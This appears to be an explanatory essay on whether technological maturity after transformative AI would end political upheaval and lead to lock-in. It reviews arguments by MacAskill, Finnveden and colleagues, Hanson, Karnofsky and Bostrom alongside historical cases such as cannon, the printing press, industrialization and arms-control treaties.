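# Technological maturity and the end of destabilizing innovation after transformative AI

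## What is technological maturity, and why might it end political upheaval?

A civilization reaches technological maturity when it has nearly all the important capabilities that physical law and its resources allow. Philosophers who think about the very long term use the idea to ask, among other things, what would happen to governments, treaties and the balance of power once almost nothing important remained to invent. No society has come close to that point, but the question has become practical for researchers who expect advanced AI to take over most scientific and engineering work and make centuries' worth of discoveries within years or decades.

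New technology has repeatedly weakened rulers and made rules unenforceable. A natural inference is that some invention will eventually upset any political order that follows advanced AI, too. The rival view is that the supply of inventions will run out, so continued invention only delays a lasting political order.

The philosopher William MacAskill defends the rival view in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay published by Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI. He compares history to a roulette wheel. Nobody can predict where the ball will go while the wheel spins, but it always ends up in a slot, so upheaval now is not evidence that upheaval will continue forever. The comparison shows only that upheaval can end. A roulette ball settles because friction slows it, and anyone who thinks history will settle has to identify what would cause that.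 Technological maturity is one of MacAskill's main candidates.

The economist Robin Hanson had already criticized much of this picture in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a 2022 Overcoming Bias review of an earlier book by MacAskill. Hanson points out that firms, clubs, cities and nations are roughly immortal, yet their values change a great deal. He finds it easy to imagine a decentralized world of competing immortals in which nobody ever takes over. But he grants that competition may make values converge in the long run, so he mostly objects to the idea that one power will impose a settlement early on.

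Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy, takes neither side in *Weak point in "most important century": lock-in*. His series of essays on AI had relied partly on the claim that the future could be settled this century, but he says he is "far from confident in the thinking here" and treats a permanently changing world as a real possibility.

### AGI, transformative AI and lock-in

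Most of this argument concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all tasks at least as well and at least as cheaply as a human. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) assume AGI that is roughly human-level, and they do not think their case needs superintelligence. The condition about cost matters as much as the one about skill. A ruler today depends on soldiers, police and clerks, any of whom can refuse an order. A ruler who could get the same work from loyal machines for less money would not have that problem.

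Transformative AI is AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did, chiefly by automating research and production. Karnofsky calls the research half PASTA, or "advanced AI that automates scientific and technological advancement". Because the term transformative AI refers to effects on the world, while AGI refers to what a system can do, a system that was very bad at plumbing and diplomacy could still be transformative if it automated enough laboratory work. An argument that invention will run out depends mainly on AI automating research.

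Openness is the condition in which several very different long-run futures are still reasonably likely, so who holds power and which values prevail can still change. Lock-in ends openness. Finnveden and colleagues say a feature of the world becomes locked in at a certain time if people were notably uncertain before then about how it would turn out in the long run, and are much less uncertain afterwards, when far fewer outcomes still have a serious chance.

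Suppose well-informed observers see four candidates for the world's long-run political order: a federation, rule by one state, rule by one company, and a lasting balance among many states. They give each a 25 per cent chance. Ten years later, they give the federation 94 per cent and the others 2 per cent each. A lock-in event has taken place during those ten years, even if the federation does not exist yet.

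MacAskill admits that this is an odd use of an everyday phrase, which ordinarily means a state that nobody can leave. He objects that the ordinary sense misses the cases people worry about most, such as a dictator who rules forever and could free everyone tomorrow but won't. Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* defines lock-in as a situation in which key aspects of a civilization's future are almost impossible to change. Finnveden and colleagues reject that definition for a related reason: applying it requires deciding whose ability to make changes counts, which is hard to settle in a world where people create beings who dislike certain changes from the start.

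Under the uncertainty-based definition, a locked-in society can still change. A society that could only ever cycle between boom and bust would count as locked in, since observers would know the range of what was coming. A world in which either the United States or China became the single dominant power might also count. Its system of government might change beyond recognition over the centuries, but the early contest would still have shaped everything after it. Lock-in also does not have to last forever. Finnveden and colleagues use the term for conditions that last at least millions of years and make a large difference to how good the future is. Hanson objects that any power on Earth would meet competition from aliens in roughly a billion years and so "forever just isn't at issue here". That objection is weaker under this definition, because a billion years is far longer than the minimum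 it requires.

The definition also has weaknesses, which its users concede. It sets no threshold for "notable" uncertainty, so it doesn't clearly separate a lock-in event from an ordinary event with long-lasting effects. It also doesn't distinguish a rash decision to freeze somebody's current opinions from the settled convictions of a society that has reflected for a long time and would still listen to a new argument, because both leave observers equally sure of what comes next.

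Upheaval and openness are therefore different things, though they are easy to confuse. Karnofsky describes a future in which rival societies of digital people, meaning minds that run on computers, constantly threaten and attack one another. Over time, the most ambitious, hardest-working and most aggressive minds come to fill the galaxy. This world would have many wars, but its long-run character would be predictable from early on. Karnofsky reserves the term "lock-in" for cases where particular rulers or ideologies stay in place, but this world also qualifies under the uncertainty-based definition. Conversely, a peaceful society that has abolished coups and wars still has an open future if it has not yet decided what it wants.

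### Three meanings of technological maturity

Writers on technological maturity define it in slightly different ways, though they cite one another as if they agreed. The usual reference is *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), in which the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a civilization mature when its capabilities bring economic productivity and control over nature "close to the maximum that could feasibly be achieved". His examples are self-replicating probes that settle other star systems, thorough control of human biology, and computers powerful enough to run emulations of human brains or new kinds of superintelligent mind.

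Bostrom's subject was existential risk, the risk that humanity goes extinct or permanently loses most of its potential, rather than political stability. He used technological maturity as the sign that this potential was within reach. He classifies survival without ever reaching maturity as an existential catastrophe, which he calls permanent stagnation. His one conclusion about stability comes in passing. Once a civilization has safely reached maturity, he notes, it has fewer potentially dangerous technologies left to discover, which is one of his reasons for thinking that a civilization that starts well would probably not be ruined later.

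Finnveden and colleagues cite Bostrom but describe maturity as the point at which civilization has invented all major technologies. In a footnote, they explain that for their purposes "major" only has to cover technologies whose invention could cause large shifts in power. In the Forethought essay, MacAskill at one point uses a broader definition, in which a mature society has discovered "essentially everything it could discover", but elsewhere he refers only to all major technologies.

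A civilization could have productivity close to the physical limit and still be open to destabilizing discoveries. For example, superintelligent machines might run a civilization whose member states uphold a disarmament treaty with automated sensors. There could be a cheap way to blind those sensors that nobody has looked for, though a serious search would find it in about a week.

This civilization is mature by Bostrom's definition. He says in a note that a civilization need not have deployed or even invented the relevant technologies, so long as it could easily and quickly do so if it chose. It is not mature by MacAskill's broader wording, because something discoverable is still undiscovered. It also falls short for Finnveden and colleagues, since a device that voided the treaty could shift power on a large scale. If the missing item were a new kind of paint, Finnveden and colleagues could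 call the civilization mature, but MacAskill's broader wording would still, strictly, exclude it.

The difference is serious for the parties to the treaty, because a state that ran the search in secret would have a week's start on everyone else. A civilization with so much research capacity could run every such search first and prepare defences, and a sensible one probably would. But its safety would then depend on someone having done so, and on the states trusting whoever did the searching. Bostrom's definition concerns what is available to a civilization as a whole, while upheavals usually begin when something is available to only one part of it.

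An argument about political stability needs the version of technological maturity in Finnveden and colleagues' footnote. This version is less demanding than discovering everything, since a world could keep inventing medicines, music and mathematics forever and still have run out of inventions that unseat governments. But people in such a world would struggle to confirm that they had reached maturity, because they would have to be confident that nothing still undiscovered could unseat a government.

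Maturity, in any of these senses, would end invention but not growth. Bostrom notes that a civilization would reach it with modest physical resources, perhaps one planet and some of its neighbourhood, and would then need billions of years to acquire even 1 per cent of the resources it could eventually reach. Any shifts of power caused by some groups growing faster than others could therefore continue long after the last important invention.

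### The argument in five steps

Neither MacAskill nor Finnveden and colleagues write the argument out as a list. Put together from what they do write, it runs like this:

1. Inventions are a main cause of political upheaval.
2. The stock of important inventions is finite.
3. Advanced AI uses up that stock much sooner than human researchers would.
4. No other cause of upheaval is strong enough to keep the future open once the inventions have run out.
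5. So openness after advanced AI is temporary.

The argument concerns destabilizing inventions, meaning new technologies or methods of organization that shift power away from those who hold it or make an existing rule unenforceable. MacAskill writes that the changes societies go through have often come from "technological innovations that disrupt existing power structures". In their section on past sources of instability, Finnveden and colleagues focus instead on how inventions change values. A new technology may favour groups with certain norms, which then gain influence, or it may alter how people communicate and so which ideologies spread. Their examples are agriculture and the printing press.

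Neither text quite supports the word "main". MacAskill says "often". Finnveden and colleagues list technological and social change as one of four sources of instability, along with foreign intervention, the ageing and death of leaders, and internal rebellion. They warn that the list is not exhaustive and that its items overlap.

The finite stock of inventions is the least defended item in the list. Finnveden and colleagues adopt Bostrom's concept of technological maturity and argue that changes caused by new technologies would "no longer play a role once society reaches technological maturity". MacAskill likewise states that at maturity "this source of disruption would disappear", which is close to true by definition, since no new invention can cause upheaval if nothing is left to invent. The substantive claim is that such a point exists and that a civilization could reach it. Bostrom separately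 conjectures that continued research would eventually obtain every important capability. For readers who doubt this, MacAskill argues that even if maturity is a long way off, technological change would slow down as people explored more of the space of possible innovations, and the disruption would slow with it.

MacAskill explicitly assumes it is at least reasonably likely that society will develop AGI within the lifetimes of people now living, and that AGI will drive explosive technological development. Humanity would then develop many of the relevant technologies in "just years or decades", and might move quite suddenly from an open future to one whose course seems clear. In Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, a short summary of the essay for general readers, he puts the chance that an intelligence explosion begins within ten years at over one in three.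 An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems speed up the research that produces better AI systems. The figure is his personal judgement, and it covers only the start of the explosion, not how long it would then take to reach maturity.

Because of this speed, upheaval would probably increase before it subsided. Finnveden and colleagues observe that wars and shifts of power come largely from social and technological processes, and that faster thinking would accelerate both. Humans living at their ordinary pace could see a lot of turmoil within a single year. The view that openness will end therefore implies considerable instability first, so instability in the early years after AGI would not refute it.

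The two texts mostly argue by eliminating the remaining causes of upheaval one at a time. Machines do not age, and medicine might stop people ageing. Loyal AI systems would not join a coup. A world government, if one existed, would have no foreign enemies on Earth. Better forecasting would spare leaders many of their own mistakes. Karnofsky works through a similar list and finds that technology is less likely to remove one item, competition between societies. Even if a government completely controlled its own territory, another government could still attack it. A reader commenting on MacAskill's summary raised much the same worry, asking what happens if several undying institutions with conflicting values fight indefinitely.

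MacAskill's conclusion is weaker than the argument requires. He writes that leaders at the technological frontier would face "far fewer disruptions" than past regimes did, but even rare disruptions would have many chances to occur over millions of years. Hanson objects that the values of organizations such as firms and nations drift for reasons that have little to do with new technology. If he is right, the end of invention would not stop that drift.

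The claim that technology caused most past upheaval supports the conclusion, but the conclusion does not depend on it. Even if inventions had caused very little upheaval, the future could still become settled if inventions ran out and nothing else was strong enough to keep it open. The claim matters because the strongest reason to expect endless change is that there has always been change. If technology caused most of that change, the historical record is weak evidence about a world without new technology, and the case that other causes are weak looks better. If plagues, successions and religious disputes caused most of it, the record is strong evidence against a settled future.

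The speed of innovation, similarly, affects only when upheaval would end. If the number of possible inventions is finite and nothing else keeps causing major change, the future stays open to such change only temporarily, with or without AI, though that period might last for many thousands of years. With AI, people now alive might have to deal with its end. Most of the dispute is therefore about whether important inventions are finite and whether the other causes of change are weak.

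The reasoning has a gap even if both are right. Upheavals happen to an order against the wishes of those who run it, but change can also come because people choose it. Finnveden and colleagues discuss institutions that would be stable against everything except a few sources of change that their members endorse, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. Karnofsky describes a future of "true dynamism", which people might preserve through specific measures that enforce diversity and even some randomness. In worlds like these, there would be no more destabilizing inventions, but observers would still not know how things would turn out. To close the gap, a defender of the argument has to add that people would eventually decide, and that their decisions would last.

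### What the argument leaves open

Nobody who makes this argument claims that the settled state would be good. Bostrom's classification includes a humanity that reaches maturity in a way that is "dismally and irremediably flawed". One of his examples is a rich and capable civilization in which machines that aren't conscious have replaced biological minds, so nobody is there to enjoy it. MacAskill thinks the people most likely to end up as global dictators are more prone than average to sadism and psychopathy. Karnofsky calls lock-in "a scary possibility by default", but says some kinds, such as permanent protection for human rights, could be good. Finnveden and colleagues say much the same, and add that some stability may be necessary to permanently rule out weapons or values that would do irreversible damage.

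The argument also doesn't imply a date, since "temporary" could mean ten years or ten thousand. Finnveden and colleagues claim that important features of the future could be determined relatively soon, but they mean soon compared with the trillions of years for which life might last. Their central claim is that AGI would make it possible to build very stable institutions, and they spend only a few pages on whether anyone would build them. MacAskill does believe the change could come within decades, but he bases this on a separate forecast about AI, which a reader can reject while accepting the rest of the argument.

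Lock-in could happen before technological maturity. Finnveden and colleagues argue that an institution with uncontested military and economic power, and as many loyal AI systems as it wanted, could keep new technology from threatening it well before invention ended. An institution willing to halt economic growth and technological progress would find this even easier. Finnveden and colleagues are especially confident that a civilization on Earth could stay stable for millions of years under complete stagnation. Bostrom likewise imagines a stable global regime that blocks further technological change, leaving humanity on a plateau far below maturity.

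They also don't present maturity as enough by itself. They list four conditions that would have to coincide for the world's values to stabilize with no special effort: civilization has reached technological maturity, humans no longer die of old age, people can easily and reliably give AI systems any goal they like, and AI systems are equally good at gathering power and resources whatever their final goals, so that no set of values tends to outcompete the rest. They call this combination "not very unlikely", but they don't predict it. Someone could agree that invention will end and still expect change, because they think the last condition will fail and some values will keep outcompeting others.

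A more general argument for an eventual settlement does not depend on invention. Suppose that each year the world has some fixed chance *p* of falling into a stable state that it never leaves. The probability that it has not done so after *n* years is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. If *p* is one in a thousand, this is about 37 per cent after a thousand years and less than one in twenty thousand after ten thousand years. Finnveden and colleagues regard this as a solid reason to expect that society will eventually stabilize some features of itself. Karnofsky adds that a society that resists lock-in gets ever more chances to change its mind, whereas a few years under a government that favours lock-in might make it permanent.

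The argument's weak point is its assumption that the annual chance of settling is fixed. If that chance begins at one in a thousand and halves every century, the probability that the world never settles is roughly 82 per cent. Finnveden and colleagues reply that if many stable states now seem fairly likely, and all of them somehow became permanently very unlikely, then some minimal stabilization would already have taken place, because the world would have settled that it will stay open. That seems right, though this is a much weaker kind of lock-in than a dictatorship with undying police, and people who want an open future could happily accept it.

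### Why the answer matters

MacAskill's essay argues against a common objection to trying to improve the long-run future. The objection is that history is so turbulent that, short of extinction, nothing people do now will matter in a million years. If that is right, the sensible priority is to survive, because later generations will always have another chance to fix what the present one gets wrong.

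If openness ends, survivors cannot count on being able to correct earlier mistakes. A bad clause in a constitution, an unfair division of territory in space, or a mistaken view about which beings deserve moral concern would become a lasting feature of the world. MacAskill estimates that the variance in the value of the future, meaning how widely the possible futures differ in how good they are, will shrink by about a third this century. He attributes most of the reduction to causes other than extinction or AI disempowering humanity. Like his odds on an intelligence explosion, the estimate is a considered guess that isn't derived from a model. On his view, much of what is at stake is how good the future will be if humanity survives.

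Bostrom is concerned about lock-in because people may not yet know what a good future would be. If so, he argues, there is great value in keeping the ability to recognize what is valuable and steer towards it. He imagines a perfectly reliable genie who offers humanity any future it wants. Even if everyone agreed on the wish, they might choose a future that looked best at the time but was badly flawed. In an open world, people could correct this serious mistake, but after lock-in they could not.

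How much this should change anyone's plans depends heavily on how long openness lasts. If it continued for ten thousand years after advanced AI, people would have ample time to repair a poor initial settlement and could reasonably put speed and survival first. If it lasted ten years, the initial settlement would be close to final. MacAskill's earlier book favoured international limits on how large or dominant any one country could become, along with a long period of collective reflection before any irreversible decision. Hanson warns against responding to the ten-year case in this way. He argues that a central power strong enough to enforce these measures would be the most likely route to the permanent order MacAskill fears, and would bring convergence much faster than competition alone.

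## How have inventions overturned rulers and rules in the past?

The argument that upheaval will end when invention ends assumes that inventions have been a main cause of upheaval in the past. Cannon, the printing press and the steam engine are the usual examples, and good ones, but they worked in different ways. New weapons change who wins wars, new media change who can spread ideas, and new ways of making things change who is rich. Some inventions leave a rule in place but make it useless or impossible to enforce. These changes can take anywhere from a week to a century, and the same invention can bring down one ruler and keep another in power.

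### Cannon against castles

For much of the Middle Ages, a lord with a strong stone castle could defy his king. Taking the castle often meant starving out the garrison, and few kings could pay an army long enough to do that. Heavy guns made sieges much quicker. In 1449 and 1450 Charles VII of France recovered Normandy from the English in little more than a year, and many garrisons surrendered once his siege guns were in position. In 1453 Ottoman artillery helped Sultan Mehmed II take Constantinople, whose land walls no besieger had breached in a thousand years.

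Cannon overthrew some rulers, but mostly minor ones. Almost no baron could afford a siege train, so guns strengthened kings against their nobles and large states against their smaller neighbours. This advantage faded in the sixteenth century, when engineers in Italy and then elsewhere built low, thick, angled ramparts that could absorb cannon fire, and sieges became slow again.

It is hard to say how much of the change the guns caused. A king needed regular taxes and a working administration before he could buy a siege train, and both would have strengthened him against his nobles even without the guns. Most inventions raise the same difficulty, because the places that adopt them first already differ from the rest.

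### The printing press and the Reformation

The economist Jared Rubin tackled that difficulty for the printing press. Johannes Gutenberg developed printing with movable type in Mainz around 1450. In 1517 Martin Luther published his complaints against the Catholic Church, and over the following decades much of northern Europe broke away from it in the Protestant Reformation. Printing seems to have helped, since Luther's 30 publications sold more than 300,000 copies by 1520. Transport was expensive and there was no copyright, so pamphlets spread mainly when local printers reprinted them, and cities with their own press had far easier access to them. But those cities were also larger and probably more literate, which could have affected their religion even without printing.

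Rubin (2014), in *Printing and Protestants*, compared cities to test whether the printing press helped spread the Reformation. A 2012 draft of the paper covers 756 cities in central and western Europe, 178 of which had a press by 1500, and records whether each city was Protestant in 1530, 1560 and 1600. A simple comparison suggests the opposite effect, since about 30 per cent of the cities with an early press were Protestant by 1600, against 35 per cent of the rest.

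According to Rubin, printers went where the customers were, and the Church was one of the biggest. It ordered indulgences, books of worship and propaganda for a crusade against the Turks. Presses were therefore common in cities with bishops, and those cities were slow to turn Protestant. Rubin adjusted for this and for other differences, including population, self-government, access to water, and distance from Wittenberg and Zürich, where the reform movements began. These adjustments could not account for unrecorded differences, such as how many people could read before printing arrived.

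To get round these problems, Rubin used distance from Mainz as an instrument, meaning something that affects whether a city got a press but doesn't otherwise affect its religion. A small group of printers kept the recipe for casting metal type secret, so printing spread outwards from Mainz roughly in rings. Rubin first used distance and the other known facts about each city to predict how likely it was to have a press, then checked whether cities with a higher predicted chance were more often Protestant. This removes the effect of unrecorded literacy or piety on where presses were set up, provided distance from Mainz is unrelated to either.

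By this method, having a press by 1500 raised a city's chance of being Protestant by 52.1 percentage points in 1530, 43.6 in 1560 and 28.7 in 1600. The published article gives the gap in 1600 as at least 29 points.

These are very large effects, and most of their size depends on the instrument. Without it, the adjusted comparison finds no effect in 1530, a gap of 9 points in 1560 and one of 11 points in 1600. Rubin checked that distance from Mainz did not predict whether a city governed itself, had a bishop or grew quickly, but no check can rule out every other way distance could have affected a city's religion. Estimating the same two steps another way gave weaker results and no significant effect for 1600. The estimates also rest on only part of the sample, 200 cities for 1530 and between 300 and 400 for the later dates, because places such as Spain and England, where every city had the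 same religion, contribute nothing.

Even with a perfect instrumental variable, Rubin's method could show only whether cities with presses were more likely to convert than cities without them, not whether the Reformation would have failed without printing, because there is no Europe without printing to compare. Rubin also says the data cannot fully separate the effect of cheap pamphlets from a possible indirect effect, in which printing made merchants and the middle classes more important and so made their cities more receptive to reform.

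A follow-up study, *A time to print, a time to reform* (Boerner, Rubin and Severgnini, 2019), looked at an earlier machine, the mechanical clock. It found that towns with clocks were 34 to 40 percentage points more likely to have a press by 1500, and again that the press helped Protestantism spread. This supports the original finding, though the two studies aren't fully independent because Rubin worked on both.

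The Reformation had other causes besides the printing press. Becker, Hsiao and colleagues (2020) reconstructed Luther's personal network from his letters, his travels and the students who came to Wittenberg, and concluded that these ties, combined with trade routes, helped cities adopt the Reformation. According to *Luther's network of relationships was crucial to the early spread* (2025), a notice from the German science news service idw, half of the cities Luther visited were Protestant by 1530, against 16 per cent of the others. Luther presumably went where he expected a welcome, so some of that gap must reflect existing sympathies. The figures are 38 per cent for towns that sent students to Wittenberg and 7 per cent for those that did not. *Diffusion of Protestantism in Northern Europe* reproduces a list of established causes that includes the press, the Ottoman threat, which distracted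 the pope and the Habsburg emperors, and the decentralized structure of the Holy Roman Empire.

That structure probably mattered for printing itself. *Media, Markets and Institutional Change* (2015), a Naked Capitalism repost of an economic study of more than 190 cities and towns, reports that cities with more printing firms produced more Protestant material, even after adjusting for how much they had printed before. A ruler can pressure one printer more easily than ten, so the press would have been less of a threat in a tightly governed country.

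The estimated effect of the printing press on the adoption of Protestantism falls by almost half between 1530 and 1600. Rubin thinks politics, the wider spread of printing and the Catholic counter-campaign had more to do with where Protestantism lasted. The divide between Germany's Protestant north and Catholic south has stayed in place since the 1600s, even though inventions kept coming. The disruption caused by one invention can end long before people stop inventing.

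### Factories, railways and landowners

In the nineteenth century, factories created rich manufacturers and a large urban working class in countries that monarchs and landowners had governed. Some rulers saw the danger to their power and tried to stop it. Francis I of Austria refused to approve a steam railway "lest revolution might come into the country".

Acemoglu and Robinson (2006), in *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective*, try to explain such refusals, which seem puzzling because a ruler who taxes a larger economy collects more money. They argue that innovation also erodes whatever keeps the ruler in office. A ruler who loses office collects nothing, and nobody can credibly promise to compensate him afterwards. They call this the political replacement effect.

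In their model, the ruler can adopt a new technology that multiplies output by α, at no cost, or block it. The citizens then decide whether to replace him. Replacing him has a random cost, which can be negative if he is incompetent enough. If he has adopted the technology, the citizens already have its benefits, so they replace him only when the cost is below zero. If he has blocked it, a successor would adopt it, so they replace him whenever the cost is less than the gain, α − 1.

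Blocking new technology can still benefit a ruler, because he is usually harder to replace when nothing has changed. New technology may enrich his rivals, who can then spend more on contesting power. It may also make threats harder to locate. Suppose a country has ten regions and the ruler knows that two are rebellious. He can send half his troops to each. After industrialization, any of the ten might be dangerous, and he has to spread the same army over all of them.

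Acemoglu and Robinson let μ stand for the ruler's advantage over challengers when he adopts the technology, and γμ, with γ greater than 1, for his larger advantage when he blocks it. His chance of keeping power is ½ + μ if he adopts and ½ + γμ − (α − 1) if he blocks, with both limited to between 0 and 1. He adopts if α times the first chance is at least as large as the second. The table shows the results for three imaginary rulers, with a technology that adds 10 per cent to output (α = 1.1) and γ = 3.

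| Ruler's advantage (μ) | Chance of keeping power if he adopts | Chance if he blocks | Expected tax base, adopt / block | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 40% | 0.55 / 0.40 | Adopts |
| 0.2 | 70% | 100% | 0.77 / 1.00 | Blocks |
| 0.5 | 100% | 100% | 1.10 / 1.00 | Adopts |

In the model, the weakest rulers adopt new technology because citizens would otherwise throw them out, and the strongest adopt it because they have nothing to fear. Only rulers in the middle, who are secure for now but vulnerable to change, block it. In an extended version of the model, blocking is more likely when the ruler also collects large rents from land, which new industry does not increase, and when the workforce is poorly educated, which reduces the gains from industry. A foreign threat makes blocking less attractive, since a backward country is easier to invade.

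Acemoglu and Robinson's evidence is a comparison of five countries. Germany and Austria-Hungary began the nineteenth century with similar industrial output per head, at 8 and 7 on an index that sets Britain in 1900 at 100. By 1913 Germany had reached 85 and Austria-Hungary 32. Acemoglu and Robinson attribute much of this divergence to how secure each country's elites were. The Junkers, Prussia's landed aristocracy, were hostile to industry early in the century. After the revolutions of 1848 they allied with the industrialists, an alliance later known as "Iron and Rye", and a constitution that let Prussia block unwelcome laws protected them further. British landowners had been secure since the constitutional settlement of 1688. They conceded votes in stages from 1832 and kept a large share of government posts into the twentieth century.

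Russia built only one railway line between 1825 and 1855, under Nicholas I. The government feared that factories would concentrate discontented workers in cities and that trains would let them move around. Defeat in the Crimean War led Nicholas's successor, Alexander II, to build railways, free the serfs and encourage industry. In 1905 Russia had a revolution. Acemoglu and Robinson think this confirmed the old elite's fears, though the revolution also came in the middle of a losing war against Japan. Japan had itself industrialized in response to a foreign threat, after an American fleet arrived in 1853. The Tokugawa shoguns, who had governed since the seventeenth century, fell in 1868, but another military oligarchy replaced them. It stripped the great lords of their powers and left much of industry to a few families close to the government.

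Acemoglu and Robinson call these interpretations "necessarily speculative" and say that firmer conclusions would need statistical tests. They infer how secure each elite was from the history, without a measure made in advance, which makes it easy to find security wherever industry flourished. The quotations from officials are stronger evidence. They show that people with a great deal to lose and good information about their own countries believed machines could bring them down.

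The cases also suggest that the historical record is a biased sample. If insecure rulers block dangerous inventions and secure ones adopt them, historians will mostly see inventions arriving in places that could withstand them. The record will then understate how destabilizing technology would have been if every country had adopted it at once. Still, British and German landowners allowed industrialization and held on to power for decades. New wealth forced them to share power gradually, rather than through a coup or a revolution.

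### Treaties and new weapons

No police force enforces rules between states, and such rules last only while the parties can check and punish violations. In 1922 Britain, the United States, Japan, France and Italy signed a treaty in Washington that capped each country's total tonnage of battleships and aircraft carriers. It capped the size of each cruiser at 10,000 tons but not the number of cruisers. The navies then built cruisers of about 10,000 tons, and in 1930 Britain, the United States and Japan signed another treaty in London to limit how many each could have.

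Meanwhile aircraft kept improving. In December 1941 Japanese planes sank or damaged all eight American battleships at Pearl Harbor, and days later they sank two large British warships off Malaya. The ships the negotiators had limited most carefully no longer decided who controlled the sea. The treaty had already ended for other reasons. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave, largely because it resented the smaller share of tonnage it had accepted, and the limits lapsed two years later.

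Multiple-warhead missiles weakened an arms control agreement. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to freeze the number of launchers they had for long-range nuclear missiles, but they didn't limit how many warheads each missile could carry. The United States had begun deploying missiles with several warheads, each aimed at a separate target, two years earlier, and the Soviet Union followed within a few years. A silo that had threatened one city could now threaten three, or as many as ten with the largest Soviet missiles. Both countries could keep to the limit on launchers while their stocks of warheads rose steeply.

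The negotiators knew about multiple warheads, so this rule was not defeated by an unforeseen weapon. The American government didn't want to give up its lead in them. The limit applied to launchers partly because satellite images could show how many silos there were but not what was inside a missile. Satellites were also an invention, and without them there might have been no agreement, because the two governments would have needed inspectors on each other's territory, which neither would then accept.

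In both treaties, a government wanted more than the rule allowed, and technology made that possible. At technological maturity, negotiators could in principle list every possible weapon, so no surprise device could appear later. But they could still exempt a weapon that one side insisted on keeping. Some failures that look technological are therefore political, and would still occur after invention ended.

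### Inventions that helped those in power

Rulers have often used inventions that later frightened them. The Catholic Church, for example, bought from printers for decades before Luther did. The telegraph helped the British in India because they already controlled the lines. When Indian soldiers rebelled and seized Delhi in May 1857, telegraph clerks there sent out a warning, which British officers in the Punjab used to disarm Indian regiments that had not yet heard the news.

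Russia's tsars had expected railways to help spread revolution, and in October 1905 a strike that spread along the railways brought much of the country to a halt and forced Nicholas II to promise an elected parliament. Early in 1906 the railways also helped him suppress the revolt, when loyal troops travelled by train along the Trans-Siberian railway and put down the rebels there.

Digital technology has a similar history so far. Protesters in Egypt used phones and social media to organize in January 2011, and the government responded by shutting off the internet for several days. Since then, governments have bought a great deal of equipment that helps them suppress protests. The Chinese state, for instance, combines cameras, face recognition and phone data, which can identify the organizers of a protest before it grows. In 1970, a dictator would have needed a very large number of informers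 to get the same information, and some of their reports would have been false.

The earlier examples still hold, but inventions have also helped rulers stay in power. A count of only the rulers whom technology brought down will overstate how destabilizing it is, because it leaves out those who survived with the help of a telegraph or a camera. The same invention can have both effects, as when artillery ruined barons and strengthened kings.

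### Succession, invasion and revolt

Some of the largest political changes of the twentieth century followed a ruler's death. Stalin died in 1953, and within three years his successor Nikita Khrushchev had denounced him. Mao died in 1976, and within a few years Deng Xiaoping was opening China's economy. Neither change needed a new invention. Finnveden and colleagues report that the economist Bryan Caplan, in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), considered succession by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and China.

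Finnveden and colleagues also cite a then-unpublished estimate by the researcher Anders Sandberg that ending ageing would keep the average dictator in power for only about four more years. This seems to conflict with the claim that death in office matters so much, because preventing such deaths should make a large difference.

Part of the answer is that Sandberg's figure is an average over all dictators, most of whom are nothing like Stalin. Suppose rivals have a 10 per cent chance of removing a dictator in any given year. A dictator saved by medicine from a natural death would then rule for about another ten years on average. If four in ten dictators would otherwise have died naturally in office, the average gain across all dictators is four years. The real numbers may differ, but the example shows how the average could be small even if a few reigns became very long. The figure also depends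 on how likely rivals are to remove a dictator. If loyal machines cut that yearly risk from 10 per cent to 1 per cent, those saved by medicine would rule for another century on average.

Caplan's claim also concerns what regimes believe, while Sandberg's concerns how long individuals rule. A party can keep its ideology after losing a leader to a coup, or bury a leader with honours and then abandon his ideology. The change in beliefs matters more to the question of whether values will settle.

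Invasion is hard to separate from technology as a cause of a regime's fall. Finnveden and colleagues cite the Aztec empire, which lasted about a century before Spanish conquistadors and their native allies overthrew it, and Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich", which lost a war after 12 years. The Aztec conquest could be classed as invasion, technology or revolt, because the Spaniards had ocean-going ships, steel and guns, and their thousands of local allies had their own grievances.

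Inventions can also weaken a government by flourishing elsewhere. Caplan thinks Soviet party members lost faith in their system partly because people in freer countries were visibly richer and happier. Frey (2025), in *How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI's Promise*, points out that the Soviet Union collapsed just as the computer revolution was taking off. Its centrally controlled electronics city, Zelenograd, could not match the decentralized experiments of Silicon Valley. The Soviet case fits Acemoglu and Robinson's picture, in which blocking invention works only until a neighbour refuses to do the same. Japan's rulers, who had nearly eliminated guns, took them up again for that reason.

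None of these studies measures the share of past upheaval that technology caused, and there may be no such number. The Reformation in Germany plausibly needed both cheap pamphlets and an empire too divided to suppress them. If either had been missing, much of the upheaval would not have happened, so nearly all of it could be attributed to each cause. The shares would then add up to far more than 100 per cent and couldn't show which cause was the main one.

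It seems there would have been a good deal of upheaval even if people had stopped inventing things. Palace coups, disputed successions and religious quarrels require no new equipment, and empires fell in periods when invention was very slow. On the evidence, technology is one of several main causes of upheaval. Its effect is strongest where a new weapon or medium reaches a political order that is already divided, and weakest where a secure elite can buy the invention first. A world without new inventions would then still be calmer than the past, but by an unknown and possibly modest amount.

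MacAskill's Forethought essay contains a reply that doesn't depend on what share of past upheavals inventions caused. He suggests that many of the other causes come from what earlier rulers lacked. They died, they could not fix the values of the next generation, and they could not build institutions that would reliably carry out their wishes after their deaths. On this view, succession was destabilizing because nobody had invented a way to prevent it. If so, technology could reduce upheavals that it never caused. This differs from the claim that upheaval stops when inventions do, and it also requires someone to get hold of the tools, want to use them, and keep control for long enough to put them in place.

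## Is there an end to what can be invented?

New technology will stop causing upheaval only if important inventions run out. The usual reason to expect this is Nick Bostrom's technological completion conjecture. In *The Future of Humanity* (2009), Bostrom conjectures that unless people more or less give up on science and technology, they will eventually gain every one of the "important basic capabilities" that some possible technology could give them.

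A technology is possible if it is consistent with physical laws and the limits of materials. Bostrom uses "technology" for all the useful information that people pass on to one another, so language and double-entry bookkeeping count as well as tractors and machine guns. A capability is something that technology lets people do. For example, airships and airliners provide the same capability of crossing an ocean without touching the water. The conjecture could therefore be true even if people never built most possible devices.

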